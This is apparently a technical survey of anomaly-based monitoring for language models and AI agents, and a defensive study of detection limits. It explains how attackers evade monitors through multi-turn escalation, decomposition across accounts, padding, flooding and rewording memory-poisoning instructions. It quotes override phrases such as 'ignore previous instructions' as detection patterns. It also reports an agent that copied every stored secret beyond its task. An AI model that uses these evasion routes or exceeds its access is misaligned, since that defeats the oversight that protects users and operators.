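Jin's result does not show that a trend is always better than a total. With $k = 1$, a cumulative sum would reach 1.18 by the fifth turn on the average attack values and stay at zero on the average benign values. The separation would be less clean in practice, because many individual benign conversations exceeded 1 at some point, but poor calibration may have caused some of the accumulated rule's false alarms. A trend rule also misses an attacker who holds steady at a moderately high level.

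Jin chose the trend thresholds on the same 44 conversations used to test them. A later test used 35 new attacks and 25 new benign conversations, again generated by a language model. The trend rule and a higher single-turn threshold together caught every attack and flagged two benign conversations. The alarm came at turn 2.8 on average, and the trend rule needs at least three turns, so the single-turn threshold must have caught some attacks by itself. With only 25 benign conversations, the actual false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 26%.

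Jin also ran four Crescendo conversations written by people, and HoneyRoute flagged all of them on the first turn. A Crescendo attack is supposed to open with a harmless question, so HoneyRoute may have been reacting to the subject, such as weapons or hate groups, rather than the escalation. In another test, it diverted 30% of legitimate computer security questions before Jin added a correction.

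### Using distance from normal as the score

SafeDream, DeepContext and HoneyRoute learned their risk scores from labelled examples, and Corll's formula adds up matches to hand-written rules, so none of these systems accumulates distance from normal behaviour. Their results show that combining turns can help when each turn's score already reflects danger, but distance measures only how unusual a turn is.

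*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies a cumulative sum to a measure of unusualness within a single prompt, adding up how far a model's uncertainty about each token exceeds a baseline. This exposes an optimised suffix that keeps the uncertainty high, while a brief spike has less effect. In a conversation, however, a lasting rise in embedding distance often has a harmless cause, because people tend to stay on a new subject for several turns.

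The effect depends on the reference point from which the developer measures distance:

| Distance from | Harmless change of subject | Slow escalation |
|---|---|---|
| A stored baseline of many users' turns | Little effect if the new subject is common, but every turn adds to the total if it is rare | Adds to the total only if the later turns are unusual |
| The conversation's opening | Every later turn can add to the total | Adds to the total once the conversation has moved far enough |
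| The previous turn | One high score, after which the total falls | Each step may be below $k$, so no total builds up |

Suppose a user plans a holiday and then asks for help with a tax return, and each tax question is 0.8 from the opening turn. With $k = 0.5$ and $A = 2.5$, each question adds 0.3 to the running total, and the ninth triggers an alarm. Measuring from the previous turn avoids this, but an attacker can then take ten steps of 0.2 in the same direction, moving 2 units in all, while the total stays at zero.

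The few tests of distance in conversations used it in other ways. Mishra and colleagues combined distance from the conversation's opening with two other signals, the amount of sensitive information gathered and the decline in refusals. With fixed weights, the combination had an AUROC of only about 0.60. A network trained on labelled conversations reached 0.92 on human-written attacks.

In *HoloAegis*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept two running averages of a conversation's embeddings, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly. The cosine distance between them is large after a recent shift and shrinks if the user stays on the new subject. On 496 conversations, a classifier using the two averages had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.66 for one using only the last turn. The margins of error overlap, and the classifier again needed labelled attacks.

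Distance from a stored baseline has had more success, but as a score for single turns. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) measured each turn's average distance to its five nearest neighbours among benign turns. On one collection of generated attacks, this distance alone stopped fewer benign conversations than a small Llama Guard classifier at the same level of protection. They also combined distance with various classifiers and selected the best version for each collection. When stopping 5% of benign conversations, the selected version still let through 47% of attacks written by human testers, compared with 56% for the best classifier alone.

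Conf-Guard sets its threshold using example attacks. Given 99 of them and a target of 90%, it chooses the least strict threshold that stops at least 90 in time. This guarantees at least a 90% chance of stopping a new attack in time, if the attack comes from the same source as the examples. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, and it may not hold for new attack strategies.

A developer could calibrate a cumulative sum of distances without any examples of attacks. They could set $k$ somewhat above the average distance of benign turns, run the test on other benign conversations, and use the highest total from each to choose $A$, as they would any other threshold. Those conversations would have to match real use in length as well as subject, because a long conversation gives the total more chances to reach $A$. A threshold set on four-turn chats could cause many more false alarms in forty-turn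 ones.

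## Harmful work split into ordinary-looking requests

A cumulative sum works only if most turns contain a little evidence, and the attackers in Pratap and colleagues' paper mostly avoided leaving any by staying polite. An attacker can also split a harmful task into requests that legitimate users make too, send each one in a separate session, and combine the answers elsewhere. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. For example, someone who wants to steal passwords might ask for a login page one day and a password-reset email the next. Web developers ask for both all the time, so the assumption that harm is unusual fails for each request on its own.

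### The limit for a single request

Let $P$ be the distribution of embeddings for normal requests and $Q$ the distribution for malicious ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the shares of $Q$ and $P$ that fall in any one set $A$ of embeddings:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A \,\lvert Q(A) - P(A)\rvert = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z \lvert Q(z)-P(z)\rvert$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no embedding can come from both. In this invented example, the embeddings fall into three regions:

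| Region | Normal requests | Malicious requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday writing | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| General programming | 30% | 35% | +5 points |
| Networks and security | 10% | 15% | +5 points |

Half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs, is 10 points, so the total variation distance is 0.1.

The limit on detection follows almost at once. A Mahalanobis threshold, a nearest-neighbour search and a trained classifier all come down to choosing a set $A$ of embeddings to flag. The recall is $Q(A)$ and the false-positive rate is $P(A)$, so

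$$\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate} = Q(A) - P(A) \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

With a distance of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, recall is at most 11%, and it would be lower in the example above. Flagging both technical regions gives the full 10-point gap between recall and false-positive rate, but at a false-positive rate of 40%. Flagging only a random tenth of the security requests would lower that rate to 1%, but would catch just 1.5% of the malicious requests. Reaching 11% would require a region containing 1% of the normal requests and 11% of the malicious ones.

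In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) apply the same inequality to detectors of machine-written text and show that it also caps the AUROC at $\tfrac12 + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2$, which is 0.595 for a distance of 0.1.

A better algorithm cannot remove this limit. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) considers a detector that knows the distributions of two kinds of text perfectly and sees equal numbers of each. Its average error is still $\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions. At a distance of 0.1, the error is 45%. Schnell adds that summarising the text can reduce this distance but never increase it. An embedding is such a summary, so the distributions of embeddings are no further apart than those of the requests themselves.

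However, recording something new about the activity can raise the limit. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, state the same bound for monitors of AI agents' work. They had AI agents write programs for playing an arcade game, along with checks that should report when a change in the game makes the program fail. The checks missed about half of the failures, although the programs' execution records contained evidence that the checks had not used. Adding randomly chosen statistics from those records reduced the share missed from 51% with one added statistic to under 4% with 32. A decomposition attack is harder to detect than these failures if the attacker sends exactly the same requests as legitimate users, because then no measurement of a single request's text can distinguish them.

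A developer cannot easily find out which situation applies. Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that if a classifier has accuracy $a$ on equal numbers of both kinds, the distance is at least $2a-1$. An accuracy of 55% therefore proves a distance of at least 0.1, setting aside sampling error. But a classifier that does no better than guessing doesn't prove that the distance is zero, because a better classifier might succeed.

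Garland's main subject is who bears the false alarms. The normal group is a mixture of people, and some of them resemble the target far more than others do. For any group $G$ of legitimate users,

$$\text{false-positive rate in } G \;\ge\; \text{recall} - \mathrm{TV}(P_G, Q)$$

Garland uses this for students whose writing resembles a chatbot's, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI service. Suppose malicious requests look nothing like most people's but lie within 0.05 of those from professional security testers, who make up 5% of traffic. A detector that catches 80% of malicious requests must flag at least 75% of the testers' requests, or 3.75% of all traffic, even if it never flags anyone else. Keeping the testers' false-positive rate to 1% would limit recall to 6%.

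### What linking requests adds

A detector can miss harmful work when each input it scores looks ordinary. If it can group one user's requests, it can score them together, and small differences from normal behaviour add up.

Take an invented case in which every request gets an anomaly score. Normal scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, malicious scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 0.2, and all scores are independent. The best way to judge $n$ requests from the same user is to add up their scores $s_i$ and rescale the sum:

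$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

$Z$ still has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for a normal user, but its mean is $0.2\sqrt{n}$ for an attacker. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is always 2.33, so recall is the chance that a Gaussian variable with the attacker's mean exceeds 2.33.

| Linked requests | Mean of Z for an attacker | Total variation distance | Recall at 1% false positives |
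|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.7% |
| 25 | 1 | 0.38 | 9% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.68 | 37% |
| 400 | 4 | 0.95 | 95% |

The false-positive rate here is the share of normal users flagged, not the share of requests. A shift half as large would require four times as many requests for the same recall. Chakraborty and colleagues derive a more general version of this pattern, in which the number of samples needed grows as $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 on single passages to 0.97 on pairs from the same source. Combining two independent Gaussian scores would raise it only to about 0.81, so the way they built the pairs may have helped.

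The calculation's weak point is its assumption that requests are independent. Chakraborty and colleagues show that more samples are needed when they depend on one another, and a user's requests do, because they reflect that person's job and hobbies. Suppose that a tenth of the variance in scores comes from lasting differences between users and the rest from variation among each user's requests. Recall on 100 linked requests then falls from 37% to about 4%, and no number of requests raises it above 5%. A harmless user whose subject is always slightly unusual produces the same steady excess as the attacker, and collecting more of that user's requests only makes the estimate of the excess more precise.

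An attacker can also pad the account with ordinary requests. In the independent case, mixing 100 malicious requests with 300 ordinary ones lowers recall from 37% to 9%.

### Requests that nobody can link

All of these gains depend on knowing which requests belong together. An attacker who spreads the work over many accounts can take that knowledge away. The detector then sees a pool in which an unknown small share $\varepsilon$ of the scores is shifted by $\tau$. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) gives the standard model for this, in which each score comes from the mixture

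$$(1-\varepsilon)\,N(0,1) + \varepsilon\, N(\tau,1)$$

Here $N(\tau,1)$ is the Gaussian distribution with mean $\tau$ and standard deviation 1. Suppose the attacker hides the 400 requests from the last row of the table in a pool of a million. They raise the pool's total by 80, but the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1,000. A test of the total with a 1% false-positive rate would detect the attack only 1.2% of the time. The test would also require knowing the normal average to within a tiny fraction of a standard deviation, and an alarm would not identify any of the 400 requests.

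Tests that look for too many high scores do better when the malicious items are few but strongly shifted. But *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* describes a boundary on how rare and how weakly shifted the items can be. Below this boundary, in the limit of large samples, no test can distinguish pools that contain malicious items from pools that don't.

A service can try to work out from their content which requests belong together. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an embedding model on labelled attacks so that fragments of the same harmful goal lie close together even when their subjects seem unrelated. For each new request, TwinGate retrieves similar earlier requests from all users' traffic. A second embedding model, which stays unchanged, helps avoid false alarms when harmless users merely share a topic. On goals not in the training data, TwinGate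 caught more than 76% with a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

That is a strong result for a system that ignores account information, but it depends on supervised training, and the data may have made the task easier. The harmful goals came from collections of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from general instruction collections, so the system could separate many of them by subject matter alone. The same three language models split both kinds of goal into fragments, which rules out differences in the splitters' writing style as an explanation.

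The result also cannot hold for all traffic. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that when requests cannot be reliably linked, a monitor cannot distinguish one actor's requests from those of several unrelated people.

### Counting capabilities across sessions

A service that can link sessions can check how unusual a combination of requests is, as well as adding up their individual scores. A particular combination may be much rarer than its parts, which the Gaussian example ignores because it treats requests as interchangeable. For example, many people ask for a login page and many ask for a password-reset email, but fewer ask for every component of a phishing campaign.

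Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, built a detector around such combinations. It uses no baseline and no distance. Experts list the kinds of attack they are worried about and the capabilities that each one requires, such as a form that captures passwords or code that sends email. After each session, a language model reads what the AI system produced, ignoring what the user claimed to want, and marks each capability on the list as present (1) or absent (0). Magnet stores the result as a vector $v_j$ and combines a user's sessions with a logical OR:

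$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_m$$

Once a user has obtained a capability, its entry in $V$ stays at 1. The user's score for an attack is the share of the attack's required capabilities that are marked 1 in $V$, and Magnet flags the user when the score for any attack reaches a threshold. For an attack that requires four capabilities, sessions marked (1,0,0,0), (0,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0) and (1,0,0,0) combine to (1,1,0,0), which gives a score of one half. The empty session and the repeated one don't affect this score, though either would change an average. A reviewer can also see from the flag which capabilities the user has collected.

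Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 cases involving phishing or an improvised incendiary weapon. The harmless cases were a mixture of real ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts. They compared Magnet with a detector that judges each session separately and with a "compression" detector, which embeds all of a user's messages, keeps the 20 most similar to descriptions of the listed capabilities, and has a language model judge those together. All three detectors used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the language model.

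The published scores are consistent with 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, so readers can infer the number of false alarms.

| Detector | Recall | F1 | Inferred false alarms | Inferred false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 0.61 | 3 | 1.8% |
| Compression | 72.0% | 0.82 | 7 | 4.2% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 0.84 | 6 | 3.6% |

Looking across sessions clearly helps. But Magnet caught only about five more attacks than the compression detector and raised one fewer false alarm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 168 harmless cases, Magnet's true false-positive rate on similar data could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. Some of its six false alarms may have been failed attacks, which an operator would probably want to know about.

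The better argument for Magnet is that it resists flooding. Isak and Dressman repeated the messages from one attack session up to 25 times, so that copies would fill the compression detector's 20 places and push out the rest of the evidence. On 100 attacks, the compression detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, although it rose at some intermediate levels. Magnet's recall varied between 62% and 73%. Copies should not affect Magnet's logical OR, so the variation must come from the language model, which apparently does not always mark the same capabilities.

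Permanent memory makes false alarms more likely over time, because harmless users also collect capabilities and Magnet never deletes them. Suppose an attack has four requirements, a harmless session has a 1% chance of producing each one independently, and the threshold is half. About 5% of harmless users would reach the threshold within 10 sessions, and 86% would within 100. Isak and Dressman found that adding harmless sessions to attackers' histories had little effect on F1, but their tests did not measure how often long-standing harmless users trigger an alarm. Deleting old entries would reduce the problem, though a patient attacker could wait for the deletion.

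Like a virus scanner, Magnet also misses new attacks, because it finds only those that an expert has already broken down into parts. It groups sessions by user ID, and Isak and Dressman assume that attackers do not spread their work over several accounts. They suggest also linking sessions by payment details, device fingerprints or IP addresses, which attackers might find harder to avoid.

### What exposed four real campaigns

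Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two reports that describe four campaigns in which the individual requests looked ordinary. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that targeted roughly 30 organisations and that Anthropic identifies as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group's software split the work into technical tasks that each seemed legitimate in isolation, and passed them to separate instances of Claude without the wider context. The operators also claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests. In terms of Garland's bound, they posed as the legitimate group whose requests are closest to an attacker's.

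This disguise worked for a while, but according to Anthropic, the persistence of the activity eventually led to its detection. Investigators then used the volume and pace of requests to work out how much of the operation was automated. At the operation's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several per second, which no person could do by hand. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the whole operation and banned accounts as they found them.

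In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, and many ordinary customers make the same kind of request.

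The three campaigns made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account, so an individual account may not have stood out for its volume. Resellers of access to Claude ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. In one case, the campaign's requests were mixed with those of unrelated customers, which is the padding from the Gaussian example on a commercial scale. One of the companies also used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as coordinated.

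Anthropic says the sign of such a campaign is variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across accounts, all aimed at the same narrow set of skills. In one campaign, accounts shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic traced the campaigns to particular companies through IP addresses, other request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity.

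An embedding detector could have found some of this activity, because thousands of near-identical prompts form an unusually dense cluster. A detector that flags only prompts far from the baseline would miss the cluster, because each prompt may be close to normal ones. Timing, payment details and IP addresses are not in the text, so a developer would have to record them separately. Neither account credits embedding distance with the discovery.

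Neither report gives a false-positive rate or estimates how many campaigns went unnoticed. All four campaigns needed a lot of output quickly, which made their volume and coordination visible. An attacker who needs only a few dozen answers could send ordinary requests at an ordinary pace from one account, leaving no burst of traffic or network of accounts to find.

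## Anomaly scores as the first filter in deployed monitoring

A service that handles millions of sessions cannot have people, or a large language model, read all of them closely. It can use a detector that needs little compute to pick out the unusual sessions and then examine those more closely, as Keenan and colleagues suggested doing with activation distance. Google has built a similar commercial product, Agent Anomaly Detection, which monitors agents that businesses run on Google's cloud platform. It went into private preview in September 2026.

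The product works from logs of each agent's prompts, responses and tool calls. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

1. Statistical and lightweight machine-learning models scan the traffic for outliers.
2. A reasoning stage, based on a language model, judges each flagged session and explains its verdict in plain language.
3. A closer analysis examines individual tool calls, including the history of their parameters.

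*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent with a tool for listing a company's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call causes an error or breaks an explicit policy, but the session as a whole is unusual.

Google Cloud does not say whether the first layer uses embedding distance. Counting tool calls might be enough to flag the inventory agent. Google Cloud also gives no detection rates for the whole system.

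One available figure covers a single threat, sessions that waste tokens, which AI companies often charge for. Google added a detector for these sessions in December 2026. It looks for signs such as a sharp rise in token use, then has Google's Gemini model review the full exchange, because legitimate work, such as a lawyer reviewing a stack of contracts, can also use a lot of tokens. *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that adding the detector raised the share of wasteful sessions caught from 29% to 76% in simulated legal work, with no extra false alarms on demanding but legitimate sessions. About a quarter of the simulated cases still went undetected, and real misuse may be harder to catch because Google designed the simulated misuse itself.

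The analysis runs in the background, about two minutes behind the conversation for the token detector. This avoids slowing the agent down, but the agent keeps working in the meantime, so a quick theft could be over before the alarm. The system discovers only agents that run on Google's runtime, use Google's Python development kit and log their prompts and responses, and it analyses them only after the customer switches it on.

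### Why rare attacks need more than one layer

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious. A first-stage detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 malicious sessions and 9,999 normal ones. Its precision is 0.9%, or about one attack in every 112 alarms. Even so, this detector would be unusually good. MTK caught only 12% to 37% of jailbreaks when its threshold was set on real users' prompts with a target false-positive rate of 1%.

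Now add a second stage with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and assume that its errors are independent of the first stage's.

| Sessions | Malicious | Normal | Share that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both stages | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

The improvement follows a simple rule. Each stage multiplies the ratio of malicious to normal sessions by its recall divided by its false-positive rate:

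$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\text{malicious sessions}}{\text{normal sessions}} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

The ratio starts at 1 to 9,999. The first stage multiplies it by 90 and the second by 95, which brings it to 0.855 to 1. If the first stage had a 5% false-positive rate instead, about 500 false alarms would pass both stages, and precision would be 15%.

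The second stage could not achieve this alone. If it read all million sessions, it would catch 95 attacks but raise 9,999 false alarms, as many as the first stage. At 0.6 seconds per session, about what Advani's faster LLM judges took per plan, it would also take a week to read them all one at a time, compared with less than two hours for the flagged sessions.

The saving in human time is even larger. If each alarm takes an hour to investigate, one person could get through the 186 or so that remain in a little over a month, whereas the 10,089 from the first stage alone would take about five years.

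The weakest assumption here is that the two stages make errors independently. The normal sessions that reach the second stage are the strangest ones, and a language model may also find strange sessions suspicious. If it wrongly flags 20% of them, about 2,000 false alarms remain and precision drops to 4%. The model could still have a false-positive rate of 1% on traffic as a whole, because these sessions are a small part of it. A developer therefore has to measure the second stage on sessions that the first stage has flagged, not on a random sample.

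### Attacks that never reach the second layer

The ten attacks that the first stage misses never reach the second, so total recall cannot exceed 90% however good the later stages are. The loss is much greater when harmful work resembles normal activity. If the total variation distance between the two is 0.1, as in the earlier example of malicious requests, a first stage with a 1% false-positive rate catches at most 11 of the 100 attacks. Loosening the threshold to allow a 5% false-positive rate raises that limit only to 15 and sends five times as much activity to the second stage.

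Adding a random 1% sample of the sessions that the first stage did not flag would roughly double the amount the second stage has to read, and the sample would contain, on average, fewer than one of those 89 attacks. Random checks are better suited to common problems than to rare attacks.

Another option is to run other kinds of detector alongside the anomaly filter. These can flag attacks that don't look unusual, though each one adds its own false alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* says Google already has a separate product for known malicious activity. It watches for connections to known bad internet addresses and for reverse shells, which let an outsider run commands on a machine. Google is also working on letting customers write their own detectors, using plain language combined with fixed rules, and test them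 on past traffic. Such a detector could, for instance, flag any refund above a company's limit, even if the conversation around it looks ordinary.

### Alerts that coding agents set off

Security teams already face many false alarms from agents. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, analysed about 16.9 million alerts for Intezer, a company that sells automated alert investigation. About 73,000 involved AI tools. Of these, 94.1% came from legitimate activity, 5.8% from unsafe uses of AI and 0.02%, or roughly 15 alerts, from real attacks. None of the attacks was a compromise caused by an organisation's own agent. The clearest cases were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait.

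These alerts came from existing security rules, many of which predate AI agents, and not from embedding distance. Coding agents routinely read stored credentials, open network tunnels and run security tools, as an intruder might. One rule at one customer produced 55% of the alerts rated critical, because a coding agent was setting up a command-line environment. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes the same problem in data from Windows computers.

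Intezer's software closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts automatically and passed 5.4%, or about 3,900, to a human analyst. The number of such alerts grew nearly eightfold between February and June 2026. Intezer sorted the alerts itself and has a commercial interest in the problem, but the gap between the two percentages would remain large even with moderate sorting errors. The data cannot show how many attacks set off no alert.

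A distance-based detector would probably raise similar false alarms if its baseline came from human users, because an agent's commands differ from a person's in pace and variety. A baseline of agent activity should reduce them, and Fishbein recommends training detection software to recognise normal AI behaviour.

But such a baseline would also contain unsafe uses. The main one Fishbein found was running agents with permission prompts turned off, so that they act without asking the user. This practice was also the largest single source of false positives, because the work itself was legitimate. A detector fitted to these logs could classify running without prompts as normal, even though nothing would then stop the agent if someone tricked it into running malicious code.

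Rarer risks might still stand out from normal behaviour. In one case, an agent that needed a single credential copied every secret stored on a Mac into a temporary file. Nobody had attacked the agent, and it was trying to complete its task.

### An embedding check on agents' memories

Mnemo, an open-source memory database for AI agents, uses embedding distance. Agents store notes in it and retrieve them in later sessions, so an attacker who gets an agent to save a false instruction can influence its work long afterwards. Mnemo's core software, mnemo-core, searches new memories for phrases typical of such attacks. For example, it treats "from now on, always" as suspicious in text from a web page but not in a message from the user.

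An attacker can reword the instruction to avoid the listed phrases. Version 0.4.4 therefore includes an optional outlier check, which compares each new memory with the same agent's earlier ones. Training the baseline means computing a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $v_j$ for each of the $d$ dimensions of the embedding. The score for a new memory $x$ is

$$z(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{(x_j-\mu_j)^2}{\max(v_j,\,10^{-6})}}$$

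This simplified Mahalanobis distance ignores correlations between dimensions, so it needs no matrix inverse and far less data, but it can miss an unusual combination of individually normal values. The minimum variance of $10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero. Dividing by $d$ makes scores comparable between embedding models with different numbers of dimensions. In the two-dimensional example at the start, the point (0, 1.5) had a Mahalanobis distance of 3, and its score here is about 2.1.

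In Mnemo's code, the suggested starting threshold is 3, described as three standard deviations. The score averages over all dimensions, so this threshold is much stricter than it sounds. A typical normal memory scores about 1, and reaching 3 requires the average squared offset to be nine times its usual value. With 384 dimensions, a memory that was ordinary in all but one would have to be about 55 standard deviations from the mean in that one to reach the threshold.

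For some baselines, the threshold may be impossible to reach, because many embedding models produce vectors of length 1, which limits how far apart any two can be. If an agent's memories have an average cosine similarity of 0.5 to one another and vary equally in every dimension, the highest possible score is 2.4, for a vector pointing directly away from the mean. Real embeddings vary more in some dimensions than in others, so higher scores can occur. Scores from held-out normal memories would still be a better guide to the threshold.

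The result of the outlier check feeds into a total, and Mnemo marks a memory as anomalous if the total reaches 0.5:

| Finding | Added to the total |
|---|---|
| Embedding is an outlier | 0.5 |
| Phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" | 0.5 |
| Self-referring instruction in text from an outside source | 0.6 |
| Burst of new memories | 0.4 |
| Length far from the agent's average | 0.3 |
| Importance rating far from the agent's average | 0.3 |

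Either an outlying embedding or a suspicious phrase is enough to flag a memory. *Module anomaly*, on docs.rs, describes the outlier check as a complement to the phrase rules, not a replacement. The rules can catch a blatant instruction about one of the agent's usual subjects, even if its embedding looks normal. The outlier check can catch a reworded instruction if its embedding is far enough from those of the agent's usual memories. A false refund policy, written in plain language and saved by a customer-service agent, could pass both checks.

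Mnemo's outlier check is off by default. It runs only if a developer has trained a baseline for the agent and set a threshold, and it flags nothing if the baseline has too few memories. The tests include a vector that the check must flag, but that vector lies about 50 standard deviations from the baseline in every dimension, so the tests don't show how well the check works on realistic attacks.

### A baseline for each agent

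Amazon also recommends a separate baseline for each agent, though its guidance to cloud customers concerns counts and rates instead of embeddings. An agent that retrieves documents and one that writes code have such different habits that a shared threshold produces either false alarms or misses, according to AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*. It suggests measurements for three kinds of agent:

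| Agent | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Customer support | Emails sent, retrievals across different customers' records |
| Coding | Rate of code changes, commands run |
| Data analysis | Number of queries, queries that combine tables |

These counts can expose group anomalies, as in the earlier example of an agent that copies a database by reading one customer file at a time.

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for the first baseline, then updating it weekly for agents that are still changing and monthly or less often for stable ones. Weekly updates can make slow drift part of the baseline that is supposed to reveal it, so they need the safeguards against gradual poisoning described earlier.

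To keep staff from ignoring alarms, AWS recommends sending drops in performance to automated investigation, unusual behaviour to human reviewers, and security problems to immediate escalation. For severe anomalies, it recommends automatic containment, in which the system saves a copy of the agent's memory and active sessions, revokes its credentials, and signals other software to stop relying on it. Restoring the agent should require approval from more than one person.

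Automatic containment makes false alarms more disruptive. In the example with a million sessions, acting on the first stage alone would interrupt 9,999 legitimate sessions to stop 90 malicious ones. Waiting for the second stage would reduce the interruptions to about 100, but would give an attacker more time.

Many security professionals say their organisations can't yet establish the baselines that anomaly scores depend on. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of security professionals published in November 2026 by Abnormal AI, which sells products that detect unusual behaviour. Nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for AI agents, about two in five said they were very or extremely effective, and only a little over a tenth fell in between.

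Respondents rated their own organisations, and the survey did not test whether the baselines caught anything. The sponsor also benefits if companies believe they need better monitoring. In answer to a separate question, about half of respondents said their organisations kept baselines for AI agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins, so many of the low ratings may come from organisations with no agent baseline.

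Some agents also don't run long enough to have their own baseline. One software company's security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, whereas AWS recommends weeks of data for a baseline. A developer could pool data from short-lived agents that do the same job, but only if the logs record each agent's actions and task. Pogorelec notes that a security team may see the network traffic without knowing which agent produced it.
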